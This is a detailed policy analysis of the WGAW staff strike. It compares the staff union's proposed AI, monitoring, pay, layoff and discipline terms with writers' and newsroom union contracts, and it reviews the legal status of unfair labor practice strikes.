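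Newsom signed two bills on surveillance the same day. AB 1883 bans AI surveillance tools that infer workers' emotional states or collect their neural data, and AB 1331 bans surveillance in workplace bathrooms. Neither law prevents an employer from counting an employee's emails. An earlier version of AB 1331 would have gone further by prohibiting audio surveillance in break rooms and cafeterias and letting employees leave monitoring devices behind when off duty, according to Fisher Phillips' *12 California bills employers should watch as state lawmakers sign off* (2025).

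In *Colgate-Palmolive* (1997), the National Labor Relations Board held that an employer must bargain with its employees' union before installing hidden cameras in the workplace. The staff union could argue that the guild must also bargain before using software that tracks individual employees, particularly if the guild could use the results to discipline them.

In an October 2022 memo, the board's general counsel, Jennifer Abruzzo, proposed a broader rule, under which the board would presume that an employer had broken the law if its monitoring, taken as a whole, would tend to discourage a reasonable employee from union activity or other protected conduct. The board never adopted the rule, and acting general counsel William Cowen withdrew the memo in February 2025. By the time of the strike, the staff union could rely only on the older principles that employers may not spy on union activity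 and generally have to bargain over significant new forms of surveillance.

### How monitoring affects workers

The best evidence on electronic monitoring comes from *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (2023), in which Ravid, White, Tomczak and colleagues combined 94 independent samples with 23,461 participants in total. They found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, and it increased stress whatever form it took. Workers had more positive attitudes where employers monitored openly and less invasively. Most of the monitoring in these studies did not involve modern AI, so the results apply more directly to call and email tracking than to a language model that reads employees' work.

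*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) compared how people respond to monitoring by an algorithm and by a person. The four experiments had 107, 157, 117 and 814 participants. In one, people recalled times when a person or an algorithm had monitored them. In two others, they came up with ideas while they believed that a person or an AI system was evaluating them. In the largest, they imagined working in a call center. Participants under algorithmic surveillance felt less autonomy than those under human surveillance in three of the four experiments, and they performed worse in both idea-generating tasks.

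In the call center experiment, participants who were told that the algorithm was meant to help them develop, not to evaluate them, felt less loss of autonomy and were less inclined to resist. The experiments used short tasks and imagined jobs, so they can't show how guild employees would react after a year of monitoring. But they suggest that staff had reason to treat monitoring by AI as a separate issue from monitoring by a supervisor, and that a rule on how the guild may use the monitoring results could remove part of the harm.

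### Whether a narrower ban could have worked

Other unions have tried rules of this kind. In 2023 the Teamsters wanted UPS to stop putting driver-facing cameras in its trucks. OnLabor (2023) reported that the union obtained a promise that the company would not use surveillance footage for discipline. A similar rule would have let the guild keep its call records and security alerts. But the guild could not have used an alert to dismiss an employee it showed to be diverting residuals payments, so the rule would have needed an exception for theft and leaks of confidential information.

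A union bargaining with the University of Washington proposed a rule that generative AI may not "inform employment decisions". The rule would not cover most security software, but it would also miss a program that scores employees without generating text. The word "inform" could also be a problem, because a manager who asked a chatbot to summarize a long file before a disciplinary meeting might violate the rule.

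A workable clause could have barred the guild from using any AI to score or rank individual employees for productivity or accuracy, while still letting it keep attendance records and use AI to detect theft, fraud and data leaks. If one of these systems raised an alert, a manager would have to confirm the facts independently before disciplining anyone, much as SB 947 will require when an employer relies primarily on such a system.

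The clause would also have to require the guild to tell the staff union which tools it was using, because a union can't easily enforce a limit on monitoring if it doesn't know what the employer has installed. In May 2026, for example, the NewsGuild of New York filed two grievances and an unfair labor practice charge accusing The New York Times of using AI to monitor unionized tech workers without notifying the union, as Flood (2026) reported in *New York Times accused of deploying AI surveillance on tech staff*. According to the Miami Herald, the NewsGuild said it had spent months trying to find out which tools managers were using, what data the tools collected and how the results fed into performance reviews.

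Such a clause would have answered the guild's objections about security, attendance and unintended consequences. The guild would still have lost the option of using AI to assess individual employees' work, and the staff would have had to accept some individual monitoring for security. The guild's loss looks fairly small, since it said it had no present intent to use generative or agentic AI. But older kinds of AI can also score employees, and the guild never said publicly whether it used them for that.

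## How the staff's AI terms compare with other union contracts

WGAW had more than two years' experience with AI rules when it drafted an AI article for its staff. It had won rules for screenwriters in the 2023 MBA, and WGAW and WGAE had since negotiated others for newsrooms. Compared with those contracts, the staff's article gives long notice and makes an unusually firm promise on jobs. It is weaker on employees' right to refuse to use AI and on what the guild must tell them about it.

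### The rules for writers

The main AI rule in the 2023 MBA is that AI is not a writer. According to WGAW's member guide *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), this means that nothing an AI system produces can count as "literary material", the MBA's term for the scripts and other writing it covers.

Suppose a studio has an AI system write a screenplay and then hires a writer to improve it. Under the MBA, the writer counts as the first writer of the screenplay. Without this rule, the studio could call the job a rewrite and pay less for it, or treat the AI draft as source material, which might reduce the writer's credit. The AI draft also can't disqualify the writer from separated rights, which give the author of original work an interest in uses such as a published book or a stage play. The protection covers only AI text that nobody has published or exploited before, so a studio could probably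 still treat a published AI-written novel as source material.

Companies must also tell writers when they hand over material that AI wrote or helped to write. Writers may use AI if the company consents, but the company can't make them use it. The studios agreed to meet the guild to discuss how they use AI and plan to use it. The two sides settled very little in 2023 about training AI systems on writers' work. The guild only reserved the right to argue that the MBA or other law forbids such training.

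The 2026 MBA keeps all of these rules until May 2030 and adds one on training. If a company licenses scripts, or the films and programs made from them, to train a commercial generative AI system, it must notify the guild in writing. The guild can then ask to discuss the license, including any payment to writers, according to WGAW's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* (2026). Jackson Lewis, a law firm, describes the agreement as emphasizing transparency, notice and the ability to monitor how companies use AI. That seems right, because the new rule doesn't guarantee writers a share of the money or let them veto a license. A studio that trained its own system on its scripts might not have a license to report.

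### Why the staff's article protects something else

Screenwriters usually work on one script or one season at a time, and the number of writers a studio employs rises and falls with the number of shows it makes, so a promise not to reduce "positions" would be hard to apply to them. Who counts as the author of a script matters more, because credit helps determine what a writer earns from it for years.

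The MBA's AI rules don't stop a studio from employing fewer writers because of AI. Its staffing rules come closest to protecting jobs. For example, the 2026 agreement requires more pay-TV and streaming shows than before to employ two writers during production, in addition to the showrunner. Since AI is not a writer, a studio presumably can't use software to fill either position.

Unlike a screenwriter, a residuals coordinator on the guild's staff gets no credit for writing a claim letter and no payment when the guild reuses it, so a rule about authorship would not help staff. The coordinator could lose a permanent job, so the staff's AI article protects the number of positions.

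However, some of the writers' rules would also have suited an office. A writer can refuse to use AI, but the staff's article provides training for employees who must use it, which implies that the guild may require them to. A coordinator who receives an AI-written summary of a contract has no right to know that AI wrote it. The article also doesn't expressly stop the guild from letting a software supplier train a model on years of staff emails and claim letters, as long as this complies with privacy law and doesn't undermine bargaining rights.

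The two contracts also treat older forms of AI differently. The rule that AI is not a writer covers "traditional AI" as well as generative AI, so a studio can't avoid it by arguing about what kind of program wrote a script, but the staff's article excludes traditional AI.

### What newsrooms have agreed to

Newsroom contracts are a closer comparison, because many journalists, like guild staff, have permanent jobs with a single employer. WGAE's contract with its own staff would be closer still, but in its summaries for members, WGAW cited it only as a model for wages. The newsroom terms below come mostly from union announcements, which may omit conditions in the full contracts.

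ABC News agreed in January 2025 not to lay off any current staff employees, according to WGAE's *WGA East Members at ABC News Ratify New Contract* (2025). The union listed this promise among the terms on generative AI, so it presumably covers only layoffs caused by AI. ABC must also bargain over the impact of new AI systems and meet the union twice a year. Full-time temporary employees get less protection, with three weeks' notice if AI reduces their shifts, according to TheWrap's *ABC News Writers Ratify WGA East Contract That Includes AI Protections*.

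CBS News may lay off current staff because of generative AI if it pays them 1.5 times their normal severance, according to WGAE's *WGA Members at CBS News Ratify New Union Contract* (2025). The contract, which more than 270 employees ratified in April 2025, also covers WGAW members, including some in Los Angeles, so WGAW was a party to it on the union side. Less than a year later, as an employer, WGAW offered its own staff a ban on AI layoffs.

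Employees at two smaller CBS units have the same severance term. Normal severance at CBS News Digital is two weeks' pay per year of service, with a minimum of eight weeks, according to TheWrap's *WGAE Members at CBS News Digital Ratify First Union Contract*. An employee with ten years' service would receive 20 weeks' pay in an ordinary layoff and 30 weeks' pay in one caused by AI. Under the guild's February draft, a staff member with the same service would receive ten weeks' pay whatever the reason for the layoff.

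The extra severance gives an employee a definite benefit, but it also gives the company a reason to blame a layoff on falling advertising instead of AI. The union then has to prove the cause, much as the staff union would under paragraph E. If the union can prove its case, a ban helps the employee more than severance does, because an arbitrator can order the employer to restore the job. ABC's ban is narrower than the guild's because it protects only current employees. ABC could probably leave a job empty after someone resigned, while the staff union could at least argue that the guild had lost a position.

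Guild staff also get 60 days' notice, compared with at least three weeks at ABC. WGAE announced no specific period for CBS News or its streaming service, CBS News 24/7. ABC's duty to give notice depends on whether an employee "may be required to use" the system for news writing or other work under the contract. If ABC bought a system that did the work without employees, it could argue that no notice was due. The guild's duty is much better suited to that case because it depends on whether the system affects pay, hours or working conditions.

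Both CBS contracts require the company to negotiate over the impact of AI "as required by law". Like paragraph D of the staff's article, this wording adds little, if anything, to what the law already requires. The announced terms at CBS and ABC concern impact, so the companies may not have to negotiate over whether to adopt a system. The guild's wording leaves open whether the guild must negotiate over adoption.

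Journalists have also bargained over the use of their names on work involving AI. Employees at CBS News 24/7 can decline a credit or byline when generative AI has been used, according to WGAE's *WGA East Members at CBS News 24/7 Ratify Third Union Contract* (2026). The online magazine Slate agreed in January 2026 to let staff contest or remove their bylines on AI-related editorial assignments, as WGAE's *WGA East Members at Slate Unanimously Ratify Third Union Contract* (2026) reported. Slate must also give details of a generative AI tool before introducing it for editorial work. The staff's article requires 60 days' notice but doesn't require the guild to include such details.

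Most guild staff don't publish under their own names, but some sign letters to companies. If an AI system drafted a claim with the wrong amount of interest, the employee who signed it might take the blame. CBS agreed to cover the legal losses of employees who use AI in line with company policy. The staff's AI article has no equivalent, but in a separate article WGAW promised to follow section 2802 of the California Labor Code, which already requires employers to cover losses that employees incur as a direct result of doing their jobs.

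As with the guild, AI was not the main cause of conflict at CBS News 24/7. Talks there broke down over raises, schedules and severance, and employees walked out for a day, according to TheWrap's *CBS News 24/7 Union Ratifies Contract With AI Guardrails*.

### How an AI clause fared at Politico

The notice period in the staff's AI terms matches one that an arbitrator has already enforced at Politico. Journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News belong to the PEN Guild, which ratified its first contract in 2024. The contract requires the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces AI tools that materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). AI used in newsgathering must also meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

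The dispute concerned two products. Politico used Live Summaries to cover the 2024 Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate, and published the summaries near the top of its homepage without human editing. They contained factual errors and broke the company's style rules, and Politico did not correct them. Capitol AI Report-Builder produced 500-word reports for paying subscribers. The reports cited journalists' work but had no editorial review, and the arbitrator found "glaring errors" in them.

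The arbitrator ruled on 26 November 2025 that Politico had broken the contract with both products because it gave no notice or chance to bargain and failed to provide human oversight. He wrote that if accuracy and accountability are the standard, AI as used in these cases "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output".

The two sides then spent months negotiating a remedy. Politico agreed to shut down the report builder and not to bring back Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *VICTORY* (2026). Because the shutdown came from a settlement after the ruling, it doesn't show that an arbitrator would order an employer to remove an AI system for lack of notice. The public account of the decision comes mainly from the winning side. *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025) also attributes the findings to the PEN Guild.

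The Politico ruling could help guild staff because the arbitrator found that Politico owed notice even though nothing in the union's account suggests that journalists had to operate either product. Subscribers used the report builder themselves. If the guild gave writers a chatbot that did part of its employees' work, the staff union could cite the ruling against the argument that the employees don't use the chatbot. Arbitrators don't have to follow one another's decisions, but they often consider them, and there are few others on AI. Before the hearing, a PEN Guild officer called the case "one of the first major tests" of enforceable AI protections in a newsroom, Talking Biz News reported.

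In other respects, the PEN Guild's contract had better wording. Politico had promised to bargain in good faith, while an arbitrator at WGAW might first have to decide whether the National Labor Relations Act required any bargaining. Politico's journalists could also rely on standards of quality, so many of the errors the arbitrator described counted against the company. The WGAW staff's article sets no standard for an AI system's work. If an AI agent miscalculated the residuals studios owed, the staff union could complain about a lack of notice or a lost position, but not about the mistakes.

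The case was also slow. The PEN Guild first filed grievances in August 2024, about 15 months before the ruling, and settling the remedy took months more. Under the guild's draft, the parties have 30 days after a hearing to file written arguments, and the arbitrator should decide within another 30. But the draft sets no deadline for the hearing. If the staff contract runs from May 2026 to July 2028, a dispute as slow as Politico's would take more than half the contract's term to reach a ruling.

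Arbitration may still be the better route. If an employer refuses to bargain, the union's alternative is to go to the National Labor Relations Board, which Columbia Journalism Review's *In a volatile landscape for AI and labor rights* described as underfunded and understaffed.

### The contracts side by side

The terms for WGAW staff in this table come from the 2026 drafts. "Not announced" means the union did not mention such a term when it publicized the contract.

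| Contract | Notice | Duty to bargain | Bar on job loss | Limits on monitoring | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGAW staff, 2026 | 60 days if AI affects a mandatory subject | As the Act requires | Yes, for unit positions | None | Arbitration |
| MBA for writers, 2023 and 2026 | Disclosure of AI material given to writers; written notice of licenses for AI training | Meetings on AI use; discussion of licenses on request | None | None in the AI rules | Arbitration of MBA claims |
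| ABC News, 2025 | At least three weeks | Over impact | Yes, for current staff employees | Not announced | Binding, but procedure not announced |
| CBS News, 2025 | Yes, but length not announced | Over impact, as the law requires | No, but 1.5 times severance for current staff | Not announced | Not announced |
| CBS News 24/7, 2026 | Yes, but length not announced | Over impact, as the law requires | No, but 1.5 times severance for current staff | Not announced | Not announced |
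| Politico and E&E News, 2024 | 60 days | In good faith, if AI materially affects duties or could lead to layoffs | Not announced | Not announced | Arbitration, which the union won in 2025 |

The staff union may have found its proposed ban on monitoring hard to win partly because the writers' contract had no matching term and WGAE had announced none at ABC or CBS (see the monitoring column).

### Whether the guild denied its staff what it asked of the studios

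Staff on the picket line told TheWrap that the guild's managers had "taken lessons from AMPTP". They were talking about management's conduct in general, but the comparison is easy to extend to AI, because the guild struck partly over AI in 2023 and its staff help enforce what it won. For example, WGAW tells writers who encounter AI at work to contact its research and public policy department, and research and policy analysts are in the staff's bargaining unit.

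The staff union's most specific complaint was that the guild refused to bargain over the decision to use AI. The guild had not won the right to bargain over that decision from the studios either. In 2023 the AMPTP at first rejected the writers' AI proposal and offered annual meetings about technology instead. The final agreement set rules on credit and pay, but on the studios' wider use of AI it provided only for meetings. The staff's article also provides for meetings, but unlike the writers' agreement it adds 60 days' notice and any bargaining the law requires.

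WGAW replied in its online guide that it had offered "robust AI protections that preserve bargaining unit positions". The reply is convincing on jobs. The guild had offered its ban on AI job losses before the strike began. Writers have no such promise from the studios, and WGAW's own members at CBS News have only the extra severance.

The promise could cost the guild substantial savings by the end of the contract because so much of its clerical work can be automated. The guild may have given up little at first, since it had no stated plans to use generative AI, and studios had much more to lose from a similar ban.

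WGAW also argued that it should not be compared with the studios, because they are among the largest corporations in the world and it is a non-profit funded by members' dues. This argument is reasonable for pay but weak for AI disclosure, because telling employees which AI tools the guild uses, or labeling AI-written documents, would cost very little.

The charge of inconsistency is strongest on disclosure and the right to refuse AI, which the guild secured for writers but left out of the article it drafted for staff. The guild could defend omitting the right to refuse, since an employer normally decides what software its office uses and a screenwriter has more independence than a payroll accountant. Telling writers but not contracts coordinators when a document came from AI is harder to justify. However, the guild's published summaries of the talks don't list either right among the staff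 union's demands, so the union may never have asked for them.

The guild refused a staff demand on monitoring, but it had not won that protection from the studios either. It advises writers to refuse AI transcription of pitch meetings, but on grounds of payment rather than surveillance, stating that a transcript gives the company written material it hasn't paid for.

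## The demands on pay, layoffs, promotion and discipline

The staff union's negotiators wouldn't name one contract term as the cause of the strike, but they described what they wanted overall. "What we are looking for is a basic standard," Dylan Holmes told TheWrap in February, referring to how the guild pays, promotes and disciplines its employees. On 26 March, Tippy and colleagues listed four core issues: pay, promotion, layoffs and the no-strike clause. The list didn't include AI or discipline. Discipline was probably left out because the two sides had already agreed on just cause and were close on most of the rest.

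On most of these subjects, the staff union proposed a fixed rule, usually based on length of service, while the guild proposed letting managers decide within limits. The guild argued that it needed to move staff where writers needed them and keep its best performers, on a budget funded by members' dues.

### How the positions moved

The table draws on the summaries that WGAW published in January, March and April. The first two don't cover layoffs, so those positions come from the guild's draft of 2 February and the staff union's draft of 26 March. All raises are on top of the 3% that staff received in August 2025.

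| Issue | Side | January to early February | March | 28 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum salary | Guild | $55,000, then $57,000 | $57,000 plus a 4% raise | Same as March |
| | Staff union | $59,737.60 | $59,737.60 | $59,737.60 |
| General raises | Guild | 2%, 4%, 3% | 4%, 4%, 4% | Same as March |
| | Staff union | At least 8%, 5%, 5% | At least 5%, 5%, 4.5% | At least 5%, 5%, in a contract ending in 2027 |
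| Promotion | Guild | Managers choose; seniority is one factor | Same | Same |
| | Staff union | Seniority | Seniority and ability to do the job with minimal training | Same as March |
| Choice of employees in a layoff | Guild | Performance and skills; seniority breaks ties | Not in the summary | Performance; seniority where records are similar |
| | Staff union | Not in the summary | Seniority, with a right to displace junior colleagues | Same as March |
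| Discipline open to arbitration | Guild | Suspension, demotion, dismissal | Written warnings and improvement plans too | Same as March |
| | Staff union | All discipline, including verbal warnings | All except verbal warnings | Same as March |

Both sides compromised on pay during the winter. The guild doubled the first-year raise it offered, and the staff union lowered its demand from 8% to 5%. The two sides barely changed their positions on promotion.

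### The lowest salaries

When bargaining began, the guild's minimum salary was $43,000. In March it offered to raise this to $57,000 and then add 4%, for a total of $59,280. The staff union wanted $59,737.60, which was $457.60 a year more. In January the gap had been $4,737.60.

According to WGAW's online guide, the guild spent roughly $9 million a year on salaries for the bargaining unit. Paying an extra $457.60 to all 115 employees, including those far above the minimum, would have cost less than $53,000, so the starting salary can't explain why the strike continued after 11 March. The two sides were much further apart on pay after an employee's first year.

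The staff union's scale had nine steps, each 5% above the last. Employees would reach a new step at the start of each of their first five years, and then in years 10, 15, 20 and 25. In 2026 figures, pay in the lowest grade would rise from $59,737.60 to $72,611.43 at the year-5 step and $88,259.64 at the year-25 step. The whole scale would go up by 5% in January 2027. Tippy and colleagues also scheduled a 4.5% increase for 1 January 2028, one day after their contract would expire. Staff would have been guaranteed this increase only if the contract renewed for another year, which it would do automatically unless one side gave notice.

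The guild offered three general raises of 4%, in January 2026, August 2026 and August 2027. From August 2027 it would add pay steps for each year in a job classification, but only up to the third year. It also offered 2% longevity increases after 5, 10 and 15 years in the same position. By the guild's count, 28 employees would receive the five-year increase as soon as the contract took effect, 11 would receive the ten-year increase and three the fifteen-year increase. An employee who was promoted would start again from zero, because the guild counted only years in the current position.

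Two hypothetical employees in the lowest grade show the effect. One joined the guild's staff in January 2026. The other joined in January 2021, has held the same position since, and earned $55,000 before the contract.

| Annual salary from | New employee, guild offer | New employee, staff union scale | 2021 employee, guild offer | 2021 employee, staff union scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | $59,280 | $59,738 | $60,466 | $59,738 |
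| August 2026 | $61,651 | $59,738 | $62,884 | $59,738 |
| January 2027 | $61,651 | $65,861 | $62,884 | $76,242 |
| August 2027 | $64,117 plus any step | $65,861 | $65,400 plus any step | $76,242 |

In 2026, both employees would earn slightly more under the guild's offer, because its second raise takes effect in August, while the staff union's scale does not rise until January. The new employee would earn about $530 more over the calendar year, even though the guild's starting figure is lower.

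From 2027, the staff union's scale would pay more than the guild's, and much more for the longer-serving employee. It would first place existing staff at the step that gave them a raise of at least 5%, even if their years of service qualified them for a higher one. From 2027, they could move up by as many as four years' worth of steps on each work anniversary until their pay matched their service. The employee hired in 2021 would move from the first step to the fifth at once. The guild's summary gives no amounts for its own steps, but they would have to add nearly 17% to match the union's pay for that employee.

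This catch-up rule also explains WGAW's warning that some employees could receive a 25% raise in the second year. The guild apparently added the 5% general raise to four steps of 5% each. The compounded increase is closer to 28%.

### Dues and agents

The guild's argument about dues is strongest on the catch-up rule. The guild valued its own first-year increases at $800,000, nearly 9% of what it paid the unit. One extra percentage point for everyone would cost about $90,000 a year, which a union of its size could probably afford. Raises of 28% for a group of long-serving employees would be harder to fund. Neither side appears to have published a total cost for the staff union's scale, so guild members could not easily judge whether their dues would cover it.

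WGAW also pointed out that staff had received the same percentage raises as writers for three years. Its March offer exceeded the raises in the writers' next contract, which increases most minimums by 1.5% in the first year and 3% in each of the next three, according to WGAW's summary. The staff replied that they needed larger annual raises because, unlike writers, they had no agents to negotiate pay above the minimum, according to TheWrap's *Writers Guild West Threatens to Cancel Awards Show*.

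The reply is fair but incomplete. Raising the writers' minimums doesn't directly help a writer who already earns more than the minimum, whereas the guild's raises would increase every employee's actual salary. The employees' lack of agents is a better argument for the steps than for larger general raises, because without steps, an employee who wants more than the general raise has to win a promotion or persuade a manager.

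The two sides also disagreed about pay for new hires. WGAW's February draft gave the guild "sole discretion" over where in the salary range to place them. The staff union wanted a say when the guild hired someone above the first step, which, by the guild's account, the union called "co-governance". WGAW warned in April that the union could go to arbitration if the guild hired a lawyer with 15 years' experience above the entry salary. The union could have done so, but its draft expressly allowed credit for relevant experience. It would have had reason to check such decisions, because starting a new employee above a longer-serving colleague undermines a pay scale based on service.

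### Promotions and transfers

Under the guild's proposal, managers would advertise most vacancies to staff for five business days before looking outside, and would interview the most senior qualified applicant. They could then choose someone else, and they could also promote an employee within a department without advertising the job. By March, the guild had added a guaranteed raise of 3% to 5% on promotion.

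The staff union wanted an open job to go to the most senior applicant who could perform the job's essential functions "with minimal training". The guild could consider a department's own employees first, and could pass over the senior applicant in "significant and profound circumstances" relevant to success in the job.

WGAW told members that under this proposal it could not promote on merit. This is slightly overstated, because an applicant who couldn't do the work would have no claim to the job. But if two applicants could both do it, the guild would normally have to take the longer-serving one, even if the other was much better. That is a real drawback for a job such as organizing writers or arguing a credits case. The guild's version has the opposite problem, because an employee who lost out could complain that managers had ignored seniority, but would have little basis for complaining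 that they had given it too little weight.

The staff union proposed that the guild could transfer an employee against their will only for just cause. WGAW objected that it could not then reassign someone whose department had too little work. The objection is a good one, because just cause is a test for punishing misconduct or poor work, and an employee with too little to do may be guilty of neither. Staff probably made the demand because they feared that managers would use transfers as punishment, since the staff union's article on discipline lists involuntary transfer as a penalty alongside demotion. A ban on disciplinary transfers without just cause would have met that concern and left the guild free to move people for ordinary reasons.

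Tippy and colleagues also proposed letting employees request a higher pay grade if their duties had changed significantly, with any raise backdated to the request. If the guild introduced an AI system that left coordinators with only the difficult cases, they could have sought more pay under this rule, but not under the AI article.

### Layoffs step by step

By late March, the two sides agreed on much of the layoff procedure. The guild would decide whether it needed to cut jobs, but it would have to give the staff union 30 days' notice and bargain over the effects. Temporary employees doing similar work would normally be laid off first. Laid-off staff would receive severance pay and spend up to a year on a recall list, which would give them a claim to vacancies before the guild hired from outside.

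The argument was about who would be laid off. In a hypothetical case, the guild's income falls and it lays off one of three residuals claims representatives, who have 12, six and two years' service. The newest has the best evaluations and the longest-serving has the worst.

Under the guild's final offer, managers would compare the three employees on performance, and the 12-year employee would lose the job, with 56 days' severance pay. Seniority would decide only if the weakest performers had "substantially similar" records. In February the guild had required equal performance ratings and essentially the same experience and abilities before seniority could decide, so its April wording gave seniority a little more weight.

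Under the staff union's proposal, the guild would first ask for volunteers. If there were none, it would select the two-year representative, the most junior of the three. The representative would have ten workdays to decide whether to displace, or "bump", someone with less service. The search would start in the same job classification, then move to the same pay grade. An agency specialist who joined last year is in that grade, so the representative could take that job if able and qualified. The specialist could then try to bump someone newer. The process would end when the last person displaced could not do the job of anyone more junior.

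The guild would lose one employee under either procedure. WGAW called the second a "chain reaction" and gave the example of a legal specialist who could displace any less senior specialist, coordinator or assistant in any department. WGAW did not mention that the employee would have to be able and qualified to do the job. That condition would stop many chains early, because the staff of about 115 has 66 job titles and few legal specialists, for example, could run the payroll.

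Even a short chain could be disruptive, though. Three employees in a row could take six weeks to decide, longer than the notice period, and departments with no need to cut anyone would have to train replacements. But the guild had accepted chains in its own February draft, under which an employee who fails probation after a promotion returns to their old job and displaces whoever now holds it. That person also goes back to a previous job, or leaves if they never had one.

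A small organization loses more from letting a strong employee go than a weak one, but the guild's argument for merit holds only if managers can tell the two apart and judge them fairly. Staff could not challenge an evaluation's content through a grievance, and they believed that managers had dismissed colleagues for supporting the union. Seniority must therefore have appealed to them, since a manager can't change an employee's hire date.

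### Why layoff rules matter for AI protection

The AI article does not stop the guild from cutting jobs when dues fall or a department has less work, and it has no rule on who is laid off. Suppose the guild starts using software that does half the work on residuals claims, and a year later cuts two jobs, citing its budget. Unless the staff union can prove that the software caused the cuts, the layoff article determines which two employees leave.

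The guild's preferred layoff rule could favor employees who had worked with AI, because its February draft counted "special skills", including training, alongside performance. The guild would have to provide AI training only to employees it required to use AI, so by choosing who used a new system, managers could influence who kept their jobs in a later layoff, perhaps without meaning to. Under the staff union's rule, AI skills would not affect who was first selected for layoff. They could still matter afterward, because a displaced employee might not qualify for a job that now involved AI.

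Displacement rights would matter most if software took over a whole type of job. The guild proposed to compare employees only with others in the same classification and department. If it abolished every position in such a group, long service and excellent evaluations would not protect anyone in it. The staff union's proposal would give the group's senior members a chance to move to other work.

However, the seniority proposal would have helped the lowest-paid staff least. Employees could not displace someone if the move amounted to a promotion, so processing assistants, who are already in the bottom grade, could only compete for other assistant-level jobs. AI might be changing those jobs at the same time. Seniority also leaves recent hires exposed to layoffs, however well they use the new tools.

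### Contractors and subcontracting

An employer can also shrink a bargaining unit by giving its work to people outside it. WGAW offered limits on this in its February draft. The guild could use temporary workers to cover absences, limited projects and unusual demands, generally for no more than three months, but not to replace staff permanently. Its use of temps, interns, contract employees, consultants or subcontractors could not reduce the number of positions in the unit. The main exception was outside lawyers, whom the guild could still hire for bargaining, litigation and arbitration.

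In March, the staff union was asking the guild to hire an in-house lawyer whenever it used enough outside counsel to fill a full-time job, according to WGAW. Tippy and colleagues dropped the demand two weeks later and accepted the exception.

The staff's draft also omits the guild's promises about temps and interns, although it keeps those about contractors and subcontracting. The staff had no obvious reason to give up the omitted promises, so leaving them out may have been a drafting error or part of a trade. The staff union's list of gains in May suggests that some version of the promise about temps survived.

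The subcontracting rule could cover some uses of AI that the AI article does not. Suppose the guild hired an outside company that checked residuals payments mostly with software. The guild might argue that the software was excluded from the AI article. That argument would not help the guild under the subcontracting rule, which does not define AI or exclude particular technologies. The staff union would only have to show that sending the work out had reduced the number of positions.

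The rule is less useful if the guild subscribes to software and has its own managers run it. An arbitrator might see that as buying a tool, and the staff union would then have to rely on the AI article.

### Discipline

Before the strike, the guild had agreed to just cause and progressive discipline, which normally starts with a warning and becomes more severe if the problem continues. The remaining disputes were over how staff could enforce those promises.

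The guild's February draft allowed arbitration over suspensions, demotions and dismissals. Staff could file a grievance about a warning or a performance improvement plan, but management's answer would be final. According to TheWrap, the staff union complained that only the "most severe" punishments could go to arbitration. That was accurate, but the guild had also agreed to just cause, as it emphasized.

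Under the guild's draft, the guild could put an employee on an improvement plan within 12 months of a written warning for poor work, and an employee who failed the plan could lose the job. If staff could not take the warning to arbitration, they would have had to wait until much later to challenge the criticism in it before a neutral person. In March the guild agreed to arbitrate written warnings and improvement plans, and the staff union gave up its demand to arbitrate verbal warnings.

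The two sides also narrowed their dispute over deadlines for discipline. According to the guild, the staff union proposed in January that management lose the right to discipline an employee if it neither acted nor started an investigation within ten days of learning about a problem. That would have been hard on managers dealing with a complicated complaint. By March the union was asking for a deadline of 20 days from the end of the investigation, while the guild was promising only to act in a "timely" way. The guild told members that it would be unable to discipline anyone after the 20 days, but the union's draft specified no consequence for missing the deadline, so an arbitrator would probably have had to decide.

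The last difference was over when the guild could skip disciplinary steps and go straight to a heavier penalty. The staff union would allow this only for gross misconduct, such as theft or threats of violence, while the guild wanted to match the penalty to the seriousness of each case. The difference probably mattered little in practice, since an arbitrator applying just cause would usually ask whether the penalty fitted the offense anyway. Three dismissals from before the contract were harder to settle because the staff union had already taken them to the National Labor Relations Board.

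## The unfair labor practice charges and the law of the strike

The staff union called its walkout an unfair labor practice (ULP) strike from the start, and TheWrap reported that its members voted in January to authorize a "ULP strike". US law gives strikers more protection when an employer's violation of the National Labor Relations Act helped cause the strike. The staff would have had that added protection only if the guild had broken the law, and no published account of the dispute reports a ruling that it did.

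### Why the type of strike mattered

In *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938), the US Supreme Court said that an employer may permanently replace economic strikers, who are employees striking over pay or other terms. The employer can't dismiss them for striking, and if they offer unconditionally to return, it must recall them as suitable jobs open up, though this might take years if their replacements stay.

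An employer may hire only temporary replacements for unfair labor practice strikers. Once the strikers offer unconditionally to return, the employer must give them their jobs back, even if it has to let the replacements go. Strikers can lose this right through serious misconduct, such as violence on the picket line.

The employer's violation need not be the only or main cause of the strike, so staff could fight for higher pay and still qualify as unfair labor practice strikers if a violation had helped to start or prolong the walkout. An honest belief that the guild had broken the law was not enough, and neither was a charge filed with the National Labor Relations Board, which anyone can file. If the board had later found no violation, the staff would have been economic strikers all along, including anyone who had walked out because the union said their jobs were safe.

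Some unions avoid this uncertainty by calling an economic strike, which doesn't require them to prove a violation but puts their members at risk of permanent replacement. Graduate workers at Harvard were on an economic strike in April 2026, according to their union's president, cited in The Stand's *A ‘first’ in OR* (2026).

Nobody tested the WGAW staff's legal status as strikers. The guild relied on employees outside the bargaining unit during the strike, and its published statements do not mention permanent replacements.

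### The alleged surveillance and the three dismissals

When the strike began, the staff union accused managers of having "surveilled workers for union activity", according to TheWrap. The union gave no date, method or names in that statement. The guild called all the allegations meritless. It added in its online guide that it had trained supervisors not to discuss the staff union with employees in the unit, and that it investigated complaints and asked for evidence. Both the accusation and the response were general, so there is little basis for judging who was right.

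The dismissals are better documented. According to TheWrap, the staff union said that one day before it went public in April 2025, the guild fired an employee involved in organizing, and that the guild fired two more members in November. The guild replied that it had dismissed the first employee for poor performance before the recognition drive began, and the other two for cause. It also said PNWSU had represented those two during the disciplinary process and received the relevant information.

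In a case like this, the board's lawyers must show that union activity was a motive for the dismissal. The employer can still win by proving that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The timing of the first dismissal is suspicious but proves little on its own, because managers can't retaliate for organizing they don't know about. The guild's point about timing isn't a full answer either, because the law protects employees who organize in private, and the staff must have been organizing before they publicly demanded recognition. The outcome would depend on what managers knew and on the employee's record, neither of which is public.

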